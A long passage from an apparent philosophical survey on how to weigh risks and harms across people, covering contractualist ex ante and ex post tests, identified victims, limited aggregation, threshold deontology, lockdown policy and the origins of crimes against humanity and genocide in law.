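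Rüger's main objection is that the ex ante test implicitly adds people's losses together. In a hypothetical case, a villain puts 26 hostages in separate glass boxes, and somebody has to tell him which of two things to do. He can shoot at the one box made of ordinary glass, killing the person inside, or at the other 25, whose heavy glass will stop the bullets but crack, leaving the hostages slightly disfigured, at 9.5 on the scale of 10. If the glass is clear and everyone can see that Zeta is in the ordinary glass box, contractualists of both kinds must save her, because nobody else stands to lose more than half a point.

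Then the villain makes the boxes opaque, so nobody knows who is in which box. Each hostage now has a 1 in 26 chance of being in the weak box. If the villain shoots at that box, each has a prospect of 25/26 × 10, or about 9.62. If he shoots at the others, each has a prospect of about 9.52. By the ex ante test, we should therefore let the person in the weak box die.

The test agrees with utilitarianism here because, when everyone has the same chance of ending up in every position, each person's expected loss is the total loss divided by the number of people. The disfigurements come to 25 × 0.5, or 12.5 points, and the death to 10, and dividing both by 26 doesn't change which is smaller. With 19 hostages behind the heavy glass, the disfigurements would total 9.5 and the test would save the person in the weak box. The individualist restriction was supposed to exclude adding up losses across people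 in this way. A defender can answer that people knowingly accept tiny risks of death for small benefits, as when they drive to a football match. But nobody has been picked out to die when they set off, whereas one of the hostages is already in the weak box.

### Breaking a policy into stages

Scanlon's original reason for rejecting the ex ante test was that it seemed to allow monstrous lotteries. Suppose a country chooses a few people at random each year and performs painful and dangerous medical experiments on them, whether or not they agree. If the experiments produced enough cures, the lottery would improve everyone's prospects.

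Frick deals with this by breaking a policy into stages. A policy is acceptable only if the people carrying it out could justify what they do at every stage to each person affected, given how things stand at that stage. Suikkanen calls this the decomposition test. The draw itself may pass, but the experiment fails. By then the woman who was selected faces certain agony for other people's benefit, and her good prospects before the draw don't justify that to her. Mass vaccination passes because the injection is still in each child's interest when the nurse gives it.

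Fried's *Can Contractualism Save Us From Aggregation?* describes a case from Frances Kamm that shows which risks a town may impose. The town may buy an ambulance and let it speed if this saves five patients for every pedestrian it kills. But the town must not set the brakes so that the driver can't stop for a pedestrian in the road whenever stopping would mean that the five patients die. Such a rule might have benefited everyone in advance, but it no longer benefits the person in the road.

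Bastian Steuwer (2021), in *Contractualism, Complaints, and Risk*, applies the test to a Second World War story that Anatol Rapoport recorded but couldn't vouch for. At an Allied air base in the Pacific, only one pilot in four survived his missions. Under a proposed plan, pilots would have drawn lots. Half the planes would have flown with more bombs and only enough fuel to reach the target, and the other half would have stayed at home. Each pilot's chance of survival before the draw would have risen to one in two, but the base rejected the plan. The stages explain why someone might reject it, since after the draw the commander would have had to order particular men to certain death.

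### Fried's dilemma

Fried, a law professor at Stanford, thinks that contractualists have no stable position between the two tests. Almost any useful activity will kill someone if enough people take part in it. If each person who would die can veto the activity for that reason, the ex post test forbids building bridges as well as giving vaccines, which John Broome called "moral gridlock". If people judge only by their prospects, and these are roughly alike, the ex ante test gives roughly the same answers as adding up benefits and harms across people.

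Many contractualists try to avoid this by treating certain harm to a particular person more strictly than a mere risk. Scanlon says we must free Jones, but he would let a company build new transmission towers, with proper precautions, even though some of the builders may suffer injuries as bad as Jones's. Fried thinks this difference depends on how we describe the case. We can describe the same vaccination programme as a negligible risk to each person or as ten expected deaths. Even someone who fires a gun at another person's head can't be certain of killing him, because the gun may misfire.

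Fried's objection seems decisive against an ex post test that gives every foreseeable victim a veto. It is less convincing against the ex ante test, which can give a different answer from adding up harms and benefits when some people face much more danger than others. Fried grants this, but she thinks such cases are exceptional for bodily harm because we rarely know who is at greater risk.

With famine and war, we often do know who will bear the risk. In Bengal, rural labourers starved while people in Calcutta received rations. Imagine a country of a million people where a new policy on grain exports would raise 10,000 landless labourers' risk of starving by five percentage points. It would also pay for clinics that cut everyone else's risk of death by a tenth of a percentage point. The policy would kill 500 labourers and save 990 other people, so anyone adding up lives would adopt it. But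 it fails the ex ante test, because each labourer's complaint against the policy is fifty times as strong as anyone else's complaint against rejecting it. Protecting individuals therefore changes the decision, and 490 more people die than under the policy, unless the government can find a way to feed the labourers and build the clinics too.

Philosophers also disagree about whether officials should reason this way in an emergency. Some have proposed contractualism as a guide to lockdowns and other epidemic restrictions, but Bognar argues against this in *Trading off lives and livelihoods*.

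### Repairing the two tests

The ex post test still has defenders. Sune Holm (2018), in *The Luckless and the Doomed*, argues only that it remains "a live option". Suikkanen tries to repair it by letting people complain about the risks they have lived under as well as the harms they suffer. If a man plays Russian roulette on his neighbour, the neighbour can object to the danger even if the gun doesn't fire. If it does fire, he can object to both the danger and his death.

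In Mass Vaccination, a child who dies under Vaccine 2 has a complaint about her death and a very small one about the risk she faced. A child with a paralysed leg under Vaccine 1 has a complaint about the leg and another about having faced a 100% risk of paralysis. If complaints about risk are weighty enough, the paralysed child's two complaints are together stronger than those of the child who dies, and the ex post test permits Vaccine 2 after all.

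The difficulty is that they would have to carry a lot of weight. Suppose again that death counts for 10 points and a paralysed leg for 2, as on Rüger's scale, and that a risk's seriousness is its probability times the harm. If having lived under a risk adds w times its seriousness to a person's complaint, the complaint against Vaccine 1 is 2 + 2w and the complaint against Vaccine 2 is 10 + 0.01w. The first is larger only when w is above about 4, so the risk of losing the use of a leg would have to be four times as bad as losing it. Suikkanen points out that some choice of weights will match whatever verdicts we find plausible. That saves the ex post test from counterexamples, but it also means that we choose the weights to fit our verdicts, so the test can't independently support them.

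Steuwer repairs the ex ante test instead, using cases partly taken from Michael Otsuka. A comet is bringing a deadly pathogen to the United States. The government can stop it in a way that causes Bob Johnson, who lives in Florida, to lose a leg, or in a way that endangers 40 million Californians. In Dust, the danger is a cloud that will kill the one Californian with a certain genetic predisposition. Nobody knows who that is, but there is already a fact about who will die. In Wheel, a giant roulette wheel kills one Californian by an objectively random process, so there is no such fact until it spins.

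On Steuwer's view, the government must take Bob's leg in Dust, because the person with the predisposition already faces a 100% risk. In Wheel it may spare the leg, because nobody faces a risk greater than 1 in 40 million. He calls the victim in Dust doomed and the victim in Wheel luckless, and thinks the doomed have the stronger complaint because they never had a chance. In a besieged town, people with type 1 diabetes are doomed in this sense once the insulin runs out, even if the commander has no list of their names. Steuwer's view also seems to handle Rüger's villain case, because the hostage in the weak box is doomed whether or not anyone can see inside, so Steuwer can justify saving him in both versions.

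Steuwer adds two arguments against the ex post test. One concerns Gas, where there is a 1 in 40 million chance that every Californian dies and otherwise nobody does. The expected number of deaths is one, as it is in Wheel. But in Wheel somebody is certain to die, while in Gas even the worst-off Californian will very probably be fine. An ex post contractualist who discounts for this must treat Gas as trivial. If she refuses, she has to add up 40 million tiny complaints, and then she can hardly stop the football fans from adding up theirs. (Emma Curran has raised a related problem about global catastrophes.)

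His other argument is that the ex post test can give different answers depending on who makes the decision. Suppose polluted water will make every Californian lose a little finger unless the authorities add a chemical that gives each person an independent 1 in 40 million risk of death. The chance that somebody dies is 63% across the state, but about 1% in Santa Barbara County, which has 450,000 people. The ex post test could therefore forbid the state government to use the chemical while letting each small county use it, although every resident would face the same risk either way.

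Steuwer's view has an odd consequence for real vaccines. If a fatal reaction comes from a random mutation, the government may go ahead, but if it comes from a gene that some children already carry, those children are doomed and have a full complaint. Officials often won't know which it is. Steuwer accepts that the mechanism matters. Rüger's deeper worry is that objective chance may not exist. If the future is already settled, all victims are doomed, and Steuwer's test would forbid Vaccine 2 just as the ex post test does.

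### Is priority for identified people a bias?

The evidence that people care more about identified victims is weaker than it used to look, though philosophers usually take the effect for granted. Deborah Small, George Loewenstein and Paul Slovic reported the best-known experiments in *Sympathy and callousness* (2007). They paid students in Pennsylvania $5 to fill in a survey, then invited them to give some of the money to Save the Children. Some students read about Rokia, a hungry seven-year-old girl in Mali, and saw her photograph, while others read statistics about food shortages affecting millions of Africans.

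In the first study, with 121 students, gifts averaged $2.83 for Rokia and $1.17 for the statistical victims. Among students who were first told that people tend to give more to identified victims, the averages were $1.36 and $1.26. The explanation reduced gifts to Rokia without noticeably increasing gifts to the statistical victims. In a later study with 159 people, gifts averaged $2.38 when people saw only Rokia, $1.14 when they saw only the statistics, and $1.43 when they saw both.

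Seyoung Lee and Thomas Feeley (2016) combined 41 results of this kind in a meta-analysis. The average correlation between identification and helping was 0.05, so identification explained about 0.25% of the variation in helping. The effect was larger when the victim was a single poor child shown in a photograph. Maximilian Maier, Yik Chun Wong and Gilad Feldman (2023) reanalysed the meta-analysis and found signs that journals had favoured positive results. They also repeated two of the 2007 studies with about 1,000 people online. In these repeat studies, identification explained 0.0% of the variation, with a 95% confidence interval from 0 to 0.3%.

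The replication used imaginary donations, and people may behave differently with real money. Its interval also only just includes an effect as small as the one the meta-analysis found. But the replication is good evidence against an effect close to the original result, in which Rokia's letter raised more than twice as much as the other letter. The original comparison also didn't isolate the effect of identification, because Rokia's letter had a name, a photograph and one child in it, and the other letter had none of these. The studies that Żuradzki describes test identification more cleanly, because the recipients stayed anonymous.

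How common a preference is doesn't show whether it is justified. Frick would give priority to the trapped miner because he faces almost certain death, while each of the others faces a small risk. Rüger points out that this is a reason to favour people for being in greater danger, not for being identified. The hungry children in the statistical letter already existed, and many were presumably as hungry as Rokia, so Frick's argument gives no reason to prefer her to them.

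Zameska (2025), in *Why Contractualism Cannot Accept Equal Treatment for Equal Statistical Loss*, offers a different justification. In Zameska's example, an agent must either fire a revolver once at a person, with one of its six chambers loaded, or destroy a sealed box that has a one in six chance of containing a person. Zameska argues that an ex post contractualist should destroy the box, even though the expected loss is a sixth of a life either way. If someone is inside, the two potential victims have equally strong complaints, and the agent could justify either choice. But if the box is empty, firing the gun endangers a real person for nobody's sake. Since we owe justification only to actual people, destroying the box is the only choice the agent can be sure of justifying.

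One objection is that the argument seems to favour destroying the box even if there is a one in six chance that it holds a hundred people, an expected loss of nearly seventeen lives. Zameska replies that contractualism has trouble with large numbers anyway and that this may count against the whole theory. In the original case, firing the gun doesn't kill more people on average than destroying the box, so someone who cares about the people in danger may wonder why the risk of acting unjustifiably should decide the matter.

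Even if the argument works, it does little to justify neglecting the statistical victims of famine. Zameska defends priority for identified people only where identifying them tells us that they exist. When a survey shows that a hundred people are dying every day in a district, nobody doubts that people there will die tomorrow, so ignoring them because they haven't been identified is a bias on Zameska's account too.

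### People whose existence depends on the choice

Some future victims will exist only because of the choice that harms them. Derek Parfit called this the non-identity problem in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). If a person's parents had conceived a few months later, they would have had a different child. Large policies change when people have children and with whom, so after a few generations a country will contain different people than it would have under another policy. Parfit imagines a community that buries nuclear waste carelessly because this is cheaper. Centuries later an earthquake releases the waste, which kills thousands of people. They had lives worth living and would never have existed under a safer policy, so it seems that the careless policy made none of them worse off.

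War can quickly change who is born. Suppose an invasion drives a man and a woman into the same refugee camp, where they meet. Six years later they have a daughter, Amina, and when she is eight she steps on a mine that the invaders laid. Without the war she would not have been born. If a complaint is only as strong as what a person stands to lose, Amina seems to have no complaint about the invasion.

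The non-identity problem applies to fewer people than it first seems to. Anyone who was alive when the war began, or who would have been born anyway, can complain about it in the ordinary way. Even Amina can complain about an official who had the money to clear the minefield when she was seven and didn't, because she already existed then. Most people who die in a famine were alive before it started. The problem matters most for slow harms, such as a ruined economy or climate, where the original choice may come generations before the suffering.

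One reply is that Amina has a right not to be maimed, and that someone can violate a right without making its holder worse off overall. The philosopher James Woodward (1986) gives the example of Viktor Frankl, who said that his time in Nazi concentration camps had deepened him. Even if his life was better for it, the Nazis wronged him. Parfit answered that someone who is glad to be alive may in effect waive the right. But people can be glad of a result without consenting to what caused it, and Amina can love her life and still demand an apology for the mine. The appeal to rights seems correct in her case, but it helps less when a policy leaves later people somewhat poorer than others would have been, because they have no obvious right to the higher income.

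Another reply appeals to types of person. Corey Katz reports that several philosophers think Scanlon's theory avoids the problem, because its principles concern what we can justify to children or strangers in general, whoever they turn out to be. Any child growing up after a war can reasonably reject a principle that lets armies leave mines behind. But a type can't suffer or complain. Zameska's argument that we owe justification to actual people supports half of this reply, since Amina is an actual person in the relevant position. But if she says that a child in her position would have been safer in peacetime, she is comparing herself with some other child, and it isn't clear why that comparison gives her a personal complaint.

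Parfit's own solution was impersonal. He argued that if the same number of people will live whatever we do, it is worse if those who live have a lower quality of life than those who would have lived. A government choosing between two energy policies can then prefer the one whose future citizens will live better, without having to show that the other would harm anyone. This seems the most natural view of the poorer future, although the problem gets much harder when the policies also lead to different numbers of people. Contractualists can't use this solution within Scanlon's test, which admits only personal objections. But Scanlon never claimed that the test covered all of morality, so they can hold that the government has a strong reason to choose the better future even if it owes that choice to nobody in particular.

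## Adding up the harm, and setting limits to the sum

A government that wants to prevent deaths can estimate how many people will die under each policy and choose the one with the fewest expected deaths, without having to identify anyone with a complaint. Aggregationists think equal respect requires this, because a death matters just as much when nobody could have named the victim beforehand.

To calculate expected harm, officials multiply each possible harm by its probability and add up the results. Suppose a flood wall would cut the yearly chance of a disaster that kills 2,000 people from 3% to 1%. It would prevent 40 deaths a year on average. If the same money would buy ambulances that reliably save 30 people a year, an aggregationist would build the wall. The basic method gives 40 deaths the same weight whether they happen together or apart, though some people would give extra weight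 to a catastrophe.

Aggregationists also deny that adding up harms ignores the separateness of persons. The forum post *Only Aggregationists Respect the Separateness of Persons* argues that their opponents are the ones who fail to care about each person separately, because they don't want all the morally good things. Someone who wants both Anna and Ben to live has two desires, and satisfying one doesn't remove the other. That supports the lifeboat captain, but the man who loses his farm to make bread cheaper can agree that every buyer's saving is good and still ask why he should bear the loss.

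### The value of a statistical life

Most regulators use the value of a statistical life to decide how much to spend on safety. Bognar explains how economists estimate it from wages. Suppose workers accept an extra $900 a year for a job that adds a 1 in 10,000 risk of death. Ten thousand of them together receive an extra $9 million, and on average one of them dies from the added risk, so the value of a statistical life is $9 million. This is the amount the group accepts for small risks that add up to one expected death, and it doesn't mean that any worker has agreed to die for $9 million.

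The US Department of Transportation valued each death prevented at $13.2 million for 2023, and it updates the figure for prices and incomes. Suppose a new rule on brakes would cut the yearly risk of death by one in a million for each of 20 million drivers. It would prevent 20 deaths a year, which the department would value at $264 million, or $13.20 per driver. The rule passes if it costs each driver $10 a year but fails if it costs $15, even though about 20 more people will die each year without it.

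The department applies one figure to rich and poor Americans alike, but estimates vary widely between countries. Bognar cites a range of $9 to $11 million for the United States, about $5.6 million for Canada, $3.5 million for Australia and $2.1 to $2.4 million for Britain, all from a book published in 2018. The figures depend on what people can afford to pay for safety and on how economists measure it, so they don't show that a Briton's life matters less than an American's. They are more useful for setting one country's safety budget than for deciding whose life to save.

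Health officials often count quality-adjusted life years instead. A year in full health counts as one, and so do two years at half that quality. By this measure, saving a 20-year-old woman with 60 healthy years ahead of her counts for more than saving seven 80-year-olds with eight each. Aggregationists therefore have to choose between counting every death equally and counting every healthy year equally.

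### Headaches and deaths

The standard objection to adding up harms without limit is Scanlon's case of Jones, who is receiving electric shocks in a transmitter room during the World Cup. Suppose each viewer's disappointment at losing the broadcast is one ten-millionth as bad as Jones's pain. With a billion viewers, the total disappointment is a hundred times as bad as his pain, so a consistent aggregationist leaves him there until the match ends.

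Giving extra weight to the worst off doesn't solve this problem. If Jones's pain is given a thousand times its usual weight, a billion viewers can't outweigh it, but twenty billion can. Voorhoeve (2015) points out in *Why One Should Count only Claims with which One Can Sympathize* that standard versions of egalitarianism have the same problem as utilitarianism, since they only raise the number of headaches needed to outweigh a death.

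Some aggregationists reply that we already accept such trades in small steps. Dougherty (2013), in *Aggregation, Beneficence and Chance*, sets out a well-known argument of this kind by Alastair Norcross:

1. It is better that one person dies than that five million people each face a one in a million risk of dying.
2. It is better that five million people each face that risk than that each has a headache for a day.
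3. So it is better that one person dies than that five million people each have a headache for a day.

Norcross supports the first premise by noting that five of the five million would die on average, and that the chance of nobody dying is under 1%. He supports the second by noting that people with headaches reasonably drive to a pharmacy for painkillers, although driving is slightly dangerous.

An ex ante contractualist can reject the first premise, because each of the five million faces only a tiny risk. An ex post contractualist can reject the second, because about five people will die to spare the others a headache. Dougherty notes that many non-consequentialists would instead reject the step from the premises to the conclusion. They deny that we can rank all these outcomes on a single scale of goodness, the way we rank people by height.

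Dougherty therefore offers an argument that doesn't use the word "better". A poisoned patient will have a headache and die unless someone brings her one of two antidotes. One will certainly save her life but leave the headache. The other will cure both, except for a one in a billion chance that it does nothing. It seems fine to bring her the second, and if so, it seems fine to do the same for each patient after her. But over enough patients it becomes nearly certain that about one in every billion will die so that the others can avoid a headache. Dougherty concludes that we can't keep both the permission to take tiny risks and the ban on trading a life for relief from headaches, but doesn't say which we should give up.

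Parfit also argued from repetition. The blog post *Parfit on Aggregation and Iteration* (2012) quotes his example of the view that we should give one person another year of life rather than give any number of other people another minute each. Suppose a community of a million people faces this choice once for each member. If it always chooses the year, everyone gains a year but misses 999,999 minutes, or about 1.9 years, and so ends up worse off than if it had always chosen the minutes.

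These arguments show that a community can't treat small benefits as worthless when it makes the same choice many times. They are less convincing about Jones, who gets nothing from the match to make up for the shocks. By contrast, everyone in Parfit's community can compare her own gains and losses and see that the policy is bad for her, and each of Dougherty's patients had reason to want the second antidote.

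### Voorhoeve's limit

Limited aggregation is meant to save Jones while still letting the number of people matter in some cases. In *How should we aggregate competing claims?*, Voorhoeve (2014) proposed the version that most of the later debate is about. On his view, each person has a claim to be helped, which is stronger the more she stands to gain and the worse off she would otherwise be. A claim is "relevant" if it is strong enough to count. We should add up the relevant claims, weighted by their strength, and help the side with the larger total.

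A person's claim is relevant if she would be allowed to save herself rather than the stranger with the strongest competing claim. Suppose she is about to become paraplegic and could use her only dose of medicine either on herself or on a dying stranger. It would be admirable to give it away, but she may keep it, so her claim is relevant to his, and enough cases of paraplegia can outweigh a death. If she only had a headache coming on, she would have to give him the medicine, so headaches are irrelevant to a death, however many there are. Lazar, in *Limited Aggregation and Risk*, thinks this link with our duties of rescue is Voorhoeve's most interesting insight, because it gives people a reason to limit aggregation even if they don't accept contractualism.

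Hart illustrates the rule with numbers in *Limited Aggregation's Non-Fatal Non-Dilemma*. Suppose losing a finger counts for 1, losing a limb for 2, paraplegia for 4 and death for 8, and that lost fingers are irrelevant to deaths but the other injuries are not. Five lost limbs add up to 10, so they outweigh one death. A thousand lost fingers would add up to 1,000, but they count for nothing against a death. They are relevant to paraplegia, though, so they outweigh a hundred cases of it, which add up to 400.

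Voorhoeve reports an online survey of 532 people, mainly philosophy students in London and members of a philosophers' mailing list. About 64% said that some number of cases of paraplegia could outweigh a young adult's death but that no number of headaches could. Another 4% thought that enough cases of either could outweigh the death, as a utilitarian would say, and 31% thought that no number of either could. He warns that the respondents were unlikely to be typical even of philosophers. Still, the survey suggests that many people share the judgments he wants to explain.

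His critics say that he chose the rule to fit that pattern. He answers that we always test moral theories partly against our confident judgments, and that his rule has independent support from the appeal to what each person may do for herself. That seems fair, but the test also has the strange implication that the more morality demands of us, the fewer claims are relevant. If we had to give up a leg to save a stranger's life, then the loss of a leg would be irrelevant when lives were at stake, and no number of lost legs could outweigh one death. People with very demanding views of morality are often utilitarians, yet under this test they would add up claims in fewer cases.

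### Horton's objections

Horton (2018), in *Always Aggregate*, raised a problem about combining groups, which Hart restates with hospital wards. Using Hart's numbers, suppose a ministry can fund only one group in each row:

| Choice | First group | Second group | Limited aggregation helps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate | 1 death | 5 lost limbs | Second group |
| Separate | 100 cases of paraplegia | 1,000 lost fingers | Second group |
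| Combined | 1 death and 100 cases of paraplegia | 5 lost limbs and 1,000 lost fingers | Depends on the version |

Some versions help the second group in the combined choice, because the five lost limbs outweigh the one death and the thousand lost fingers outweigh the hundred cases of paraplegia. But if the ministry had begun with only the dying man on the first ward and the thousand people about to lose fingers on the second, it would have helped the man. Suppose a hundred people facing paraplegia then join his ward, and five people facing the loss of a limb join the other. It would be absurd to abandon his ward when the people who joined it are more numerous and face worse injuries than those who joined the other.

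Other versions avoid this by helping the first group in the combined choice. But then the ministry would help the second group both times if it decided separately, and the first group if it combined the decisions. Hart accepts this result. He compares it to a football team whose players are individually worse than their opponents but play better together. He also argues that claims interact, because it is wrong to count lost fingers when a man is dying. This may be a good reply for a single rescuer, but it is awkward for a government, because whether a thousand people lose their fingers could depend on whether the treasury funds two wards in one vote or two.

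Wu, in *Aggregation and Reductio*, gives an example with choices spread over three days. Suppose that 20 arms outweigh a life, 20 fingers outweigh an arm, and no number of fingers outweighs a life. The agent can save only one group each day:

- On Monday she can save 2 lives or 40 arms, so she saves the arms.
- On Tuesday she can save 80 arms or 1,600 fingers, so she saves the fingers.
- On Wednesday she can save 3,200 fingers or 1 life, so she saves the life.

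She has saved 1 life, 40 arms and 1,600 fingers. If she had made the opposite choice every day, she would have saved 2 lives, 80 arms and 3,200 fingers, twice as many of each.

Wu devised the example in response to Horton, who argues from small risks in *Aggregation, Risk, and Reductio* (2020) that no adequate form of limited aggregation is possible. In Wu's retelling, you can cure someone's headache by pressing a button that gives another person a minute chance of being killed in a lottery. That seems permissible. But pressing a long enough row of buttons cures a huge number of headaches and kills one person, which limited aggregation forbids.

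Wu thinks Horton is wrong to assume that a series of permissible choices must itself be permissible. In his counterexample, you needn't give up a tiny fraction of a cent so that one stranger gains a dollar, but if you face that choice often enough, refusing every time means keeping one dollar while a vast number of strangers each miss out on one. The example casts doubt on the assumption in general but doesn't settle what the agent should do on Monday. If she knows which choices are coming, it is sensible to judge the week's plan as a whole. A health ministry can't do this, because it makes decisions indefinitely and never sees the whole list.

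### When the harm is uncertain

Limited aggregationists also have to decide whether a small risk of death counts as a small claim or as a claim about death. Francis (2024), in *Aggregating Small Risks of Serious Harms*, imagines that we can either save a hundred Texans from certain death or remove a one in ten thousand chance that all eight million New Yorkers will be killed. An aggregationist protects New York, because that saves 800 lives on average. A limited aggregationist who first discounts each New Yorker's claim to a ten-thousandth of a death finds it too small to count against a Texan's claim, and saves the Texans.

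Francis thinks this is a mistake. He proposes judging whether a claim is relevant by how bad the harm would be, and discounting for probability only when adding claims up. The New Yorkers' claims concern death, so they are relevant, and together they count as 800 deaths. His approach lets a government prepare for an unlikely pandemic even when it could spend the money on patients who are already ill.

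It is hard to do this without forbidding ordinary activities. Lazar points out that it would be absurd to give a tiny chance of killing someone on the way to the shops as much weight as a certain death. If every risk of death, however small, made all headaches irrelevant, it would be wrong to drive to a pharmacy for someone else's aspirin. So a limited aggregationist who agrees with Francis about New York still has to explain why a headache can sometimes outweigh a one in a billion risk of death on the road.

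### Rights that give way to catastrophe

Limited aggregation is mostly about whom to help. Threshold deontologists address whether enough lives at stake can justify violating someone's rights, for example by torturing a bomber's child to make him talk. They hold that rights rule this out until the harm becomes catastrophic, at which point preventing it takes priority. If the threshold were 10,000 deaths, it would be wrong for officials to torture the child to save 50 people or 5,000, but permissible to save a city.

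Even Nozick, who defended rights as firm limits on what anyone may do, left this possibility open. In a footnote to *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* he asked whether people may violate these limits to prevent "catastrophic moral horror", and said he hoped largely to avoid the question.

Michael Walzer gave a fuller answer for war in *Just and Unjust Wars* (1977). He argued that a state may deliberately attack civilians only in a "supreme emergency", when the danger is both imminent and of an extreme kind, such as conquest by the Nazis. Likely defeat in an ordinary war isn't enough. Walzer thought that Britain may have faced such an emergency when it began bombing German cities and had few other ways to fight back. But the emergency passed long before the bombing reached its peak, so he concluded that most of the German civilians it killed died without moral justification. He also rejected the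 argument that bombing Hiroshima was justified because it saved lives overall.

Larry Alexander and other critics argue that any threshold is arbitrary. If the threshold is 10,000 deaths, torture is wrong when the bomb threatens 9,999 people and permissible when one more person walks into the building, and it is hard to see how one person could make that difference. A threshold deontologist can reply that many real distinctions lack a sharp edge. No exact number of grains makes a heap, but a heap still differs from a handful. She can also use a ratio, so that violating one person's rights must save a thousand lives and violating two people's rights must save two thousand. This removes the single cut-off for all cases, but she still can't say why the ratio is a thousand and not five hundred.

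This view is arbitrary in a way that others are too. Voorhoeve has to draw a line between relevant and irrelevant claims, and regulators base the price of a statistical life largely on wages. Threshold deontologists also have to decide which harms count towards a catastrophe. If headaches count, enough of them would justify torture, so threshold deontologists probably need something like Voorhoeve's limit too.

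The danger that rulers will lie about emergencies, or deceive themselves, seems more serious. Sen credits India's democracy with preventing famine, but in June 1975 Indira Gandhi's government declared an emergency there, citing internal disturbance. It detained more than 100,000 people without trial, and the following year India's Supreme Court held that they could not challenge their detention. Officials carried out about eight million sterilisations in one year, many of them coerced.

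Adding up the harm can itself support a strict rule. Suppose leaders claim a supreme emergency ten times. They are right one time, and violating rights saves 10,000 lives. The other nine times they are wrong, and they kill 2,000 people each time without saving anyone. Overall, 10,000 people are saved and 18,000 are killed, so an absolute ban on violating rights would have been better even though one of the emergencies was real.

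International law takes a middle course. The International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights lets a state suspend some rights, such as free movement, in an emergency that "threatens the life of the nation", but only as far as the situation strictly requires. It never allows torture, slavery or arbitrary killing. The law is less clear when a state's very survival is at stake. In 1996 the International Court of Justice said it could not decide whether using nuclear weapons would be unlawful in that situation.

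### Lockdowns

Most governments faced a less extreme version of these choices in 2020. By spring, more than half of the world's population was under some kind of lockdown, according to a study that Bognar cites. In Melbourne, residents could not travel more than five kilometres from home and could exercise outdoors for only an hour a day. The virus was far more dangerous to people over 65, while many of the burdens of the response fell on the young, so Bognar describes the response as a massive redistribution of risk from the old to the young.

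Whether a lockdown passes a cost-benefit test can depend on whether the test counts deaths or years of life. Suppose a country of ten million people produces $500 billion a year. A two-month lockdown would cut output by 30% while it lasted, costing $25 billion, and would prevent 5,000 deaths, mostly of old people. At $13.2 million a life, the benefit is $66 billion and the lockdown passes easily. But if each person saved would have had eight more healthy years, and the country values a healthy year at $100,000, the benefit is only $4 billion and the lockdown fails.

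A limited aggregationist also needs to know who pays. If everyone loses $2,500, each person would arguably have to accept that loss to save a stranger's life. The losses are then irrelevant, and the lockdown goes ahead. But if 100,000 people bear the whole cost and each loses a business worth $250,000, their claims are probably relevant. There are twenty owners for every death prevented, so their claims might outweigh those of the people who would otherwise die. The total cost is the same in both cases, and the government could turn the second into the first by taxing everyone to compensate the owners. Compensation is therefore part of the justification for the lockdown.

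Bognar thinks limited aggregation fails when small harms recur. In his example, an old person would lose 5 units of well-being by dying without a lockdown, and a young person would lose 0.1 units a year for 49 years with one, perhaps through lower pay. Each year's loss is too small to be relevant to a death, but together they come to 4.9. He argues that the contractualist must either ignore a nearly equal burden on a greater number of people or let trivial harms outweigh a death. This doesn't seem to be a real dilemma, because a person's complaint depends on everything she would lose. Contractualists have never objected to adding up harms within one life, so they can say that the young person's complaint is 4.9, which is plainly relevant.

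Bognar's other objection concerns liberty. Stephen John and Emma Curran, who defend a contractualist approach, argue that in a pandemic everyone may endanger everyone else, so a strict lockdown is the moral starting point and people have to justify relaxing it. Bognar replies that the same reasoning would apply to every seasonal cold and would keep kindergartens permanently closed. He would start from the least restrictive policy and make the government justify each added restriction. That seems the better default, partly because it guards against rulers who exaggerate an emergency.

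The actual numbers are much less certain than those in the example. Seth Flaxman and colleagues (2020) estimated that restrictions in 11 European countries had prevented about 3.1 million deaths by early May 2020. But their model assumed that people would not have changed their behaviour without the restrictions, and many would have stayed at home anyway. Austan Goolsbee and Chad Syverson (2021) found that visits to American businesses fell by 60% and that legal restrictions explained only 7 percentage points of the fall. If that holds more widely, lockdown orders saved fewer lives than the first estimates suggest and also did less economic damage.

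In poor countries the contrast between lives and livelihoods can be misleading. India locked down in March 2020 with a few hours' notice, and the Centre for Monitoring Indian Economy, a research firm, estimated that 122 million people had lost their jobs by the end of April. As Sen argued, people can starve because they lose their wages, so an aggregationist weighing such a lockdown has to count possible deaths on both sides.

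## Protecting peoples, groups and humanity

Two massacres can kill the same number of people and still differ in what they destroy. If soldiers kill 10,000 people from all over a large country, its language and customs survive, but if they kill the last 10,000 speakers of a language, a people disappears too. Neither the death toll nor a list of the victims' names shows this loss. Supporters of collective rights therefore want the law to protect peoples, and perhaps humanity, as well as individuals. War is a good test of their view because we usually think of it as something one country does to another.

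### Lauterpacht and Lemkin

The terms "crimes against humanity" and "genocide" entered international law in the 1940s, largely through Hersch Lauterpacht and Raphael Lemkin, two lawyers who had studied in the same city, now Lviv in Ukraine. Lauterpacht taught at Cambridge, and Lemkin had fled to the United States. The Nazis murdered both men's parents and many other relatives, according to *Hersch Lauterpacht and early formulations of crimes against humanity* (2021). Philippe Sands, who told their stories in *East West Street*, says the book's central question is whether we want the law to protect us as individuals or as members of a group.

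Lauterpacht wanted international law to protect individuals rather than groups. Before 1945 it left governments largely free to treat their own citizens as they liked, so the laws of war did not clearly cover Germany's murder of German Jews. According to McLoughlin's *Limitless Achievement* (2016), Lauterpacht wanted inalienable rights that people could enforce against the state. In the summer of 1945 he suggested the heading "crimes against humanity" to Robert Jackson, the chief American prosecutor at Nuremberg. He also feared that a law about groups would encourage people to see one another as members of rival tribes, and he expected prosecutors to struggle to prove that anyone intended to destroy a group.

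The Nuremberg charter's definition of crimes against humanity covered murder, extermination, enslavement, deportation and similar acts against any civilian population, but only if they were connected with the war. The Rome Statute later dropped that condition. Under the statute, a murder is a crime against humanity if it forms part of "a widespread or systematic attack" on civilians and the killer knows of the attack. The victim is an individual, but her murder counts as this crime only if it belongs to a larger attack.

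Lemkin thought this approach missed what the Nazis were trying to do. They persecuted people for belonging to a group, and he believed that when a nation disappears, the world also loses what that nation would have contributed to its culture. He coined "genocide" from the Greek for race or tribe and the Latin for killing. In *Axis Rule in Occupied Europe*, Lemkin (1944) defined it as "the destruction of a nation or of an ethnic group" and listed economic, cultural and religious methods alongside physical ones. One method he described was rationing food by race.

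The Genocide Convention of 1948 is narrower. It covers five kinds of act, including killing a group's members, preventing births and imposing living conditions meant to destroy the group physically. The perpetrator must intend to destroy a national, ethnic, racial or religious group "in whole or in part". The convention leaves out political groups and most attacks on culture. Moses argues in *The Holocaust, Genocide and the Origins of the Commensurability Problem* that Lemkin originally made the concept of genocide broad for immediate political reasons, to cover both Jewish and non-Jewish victims of the occupation.

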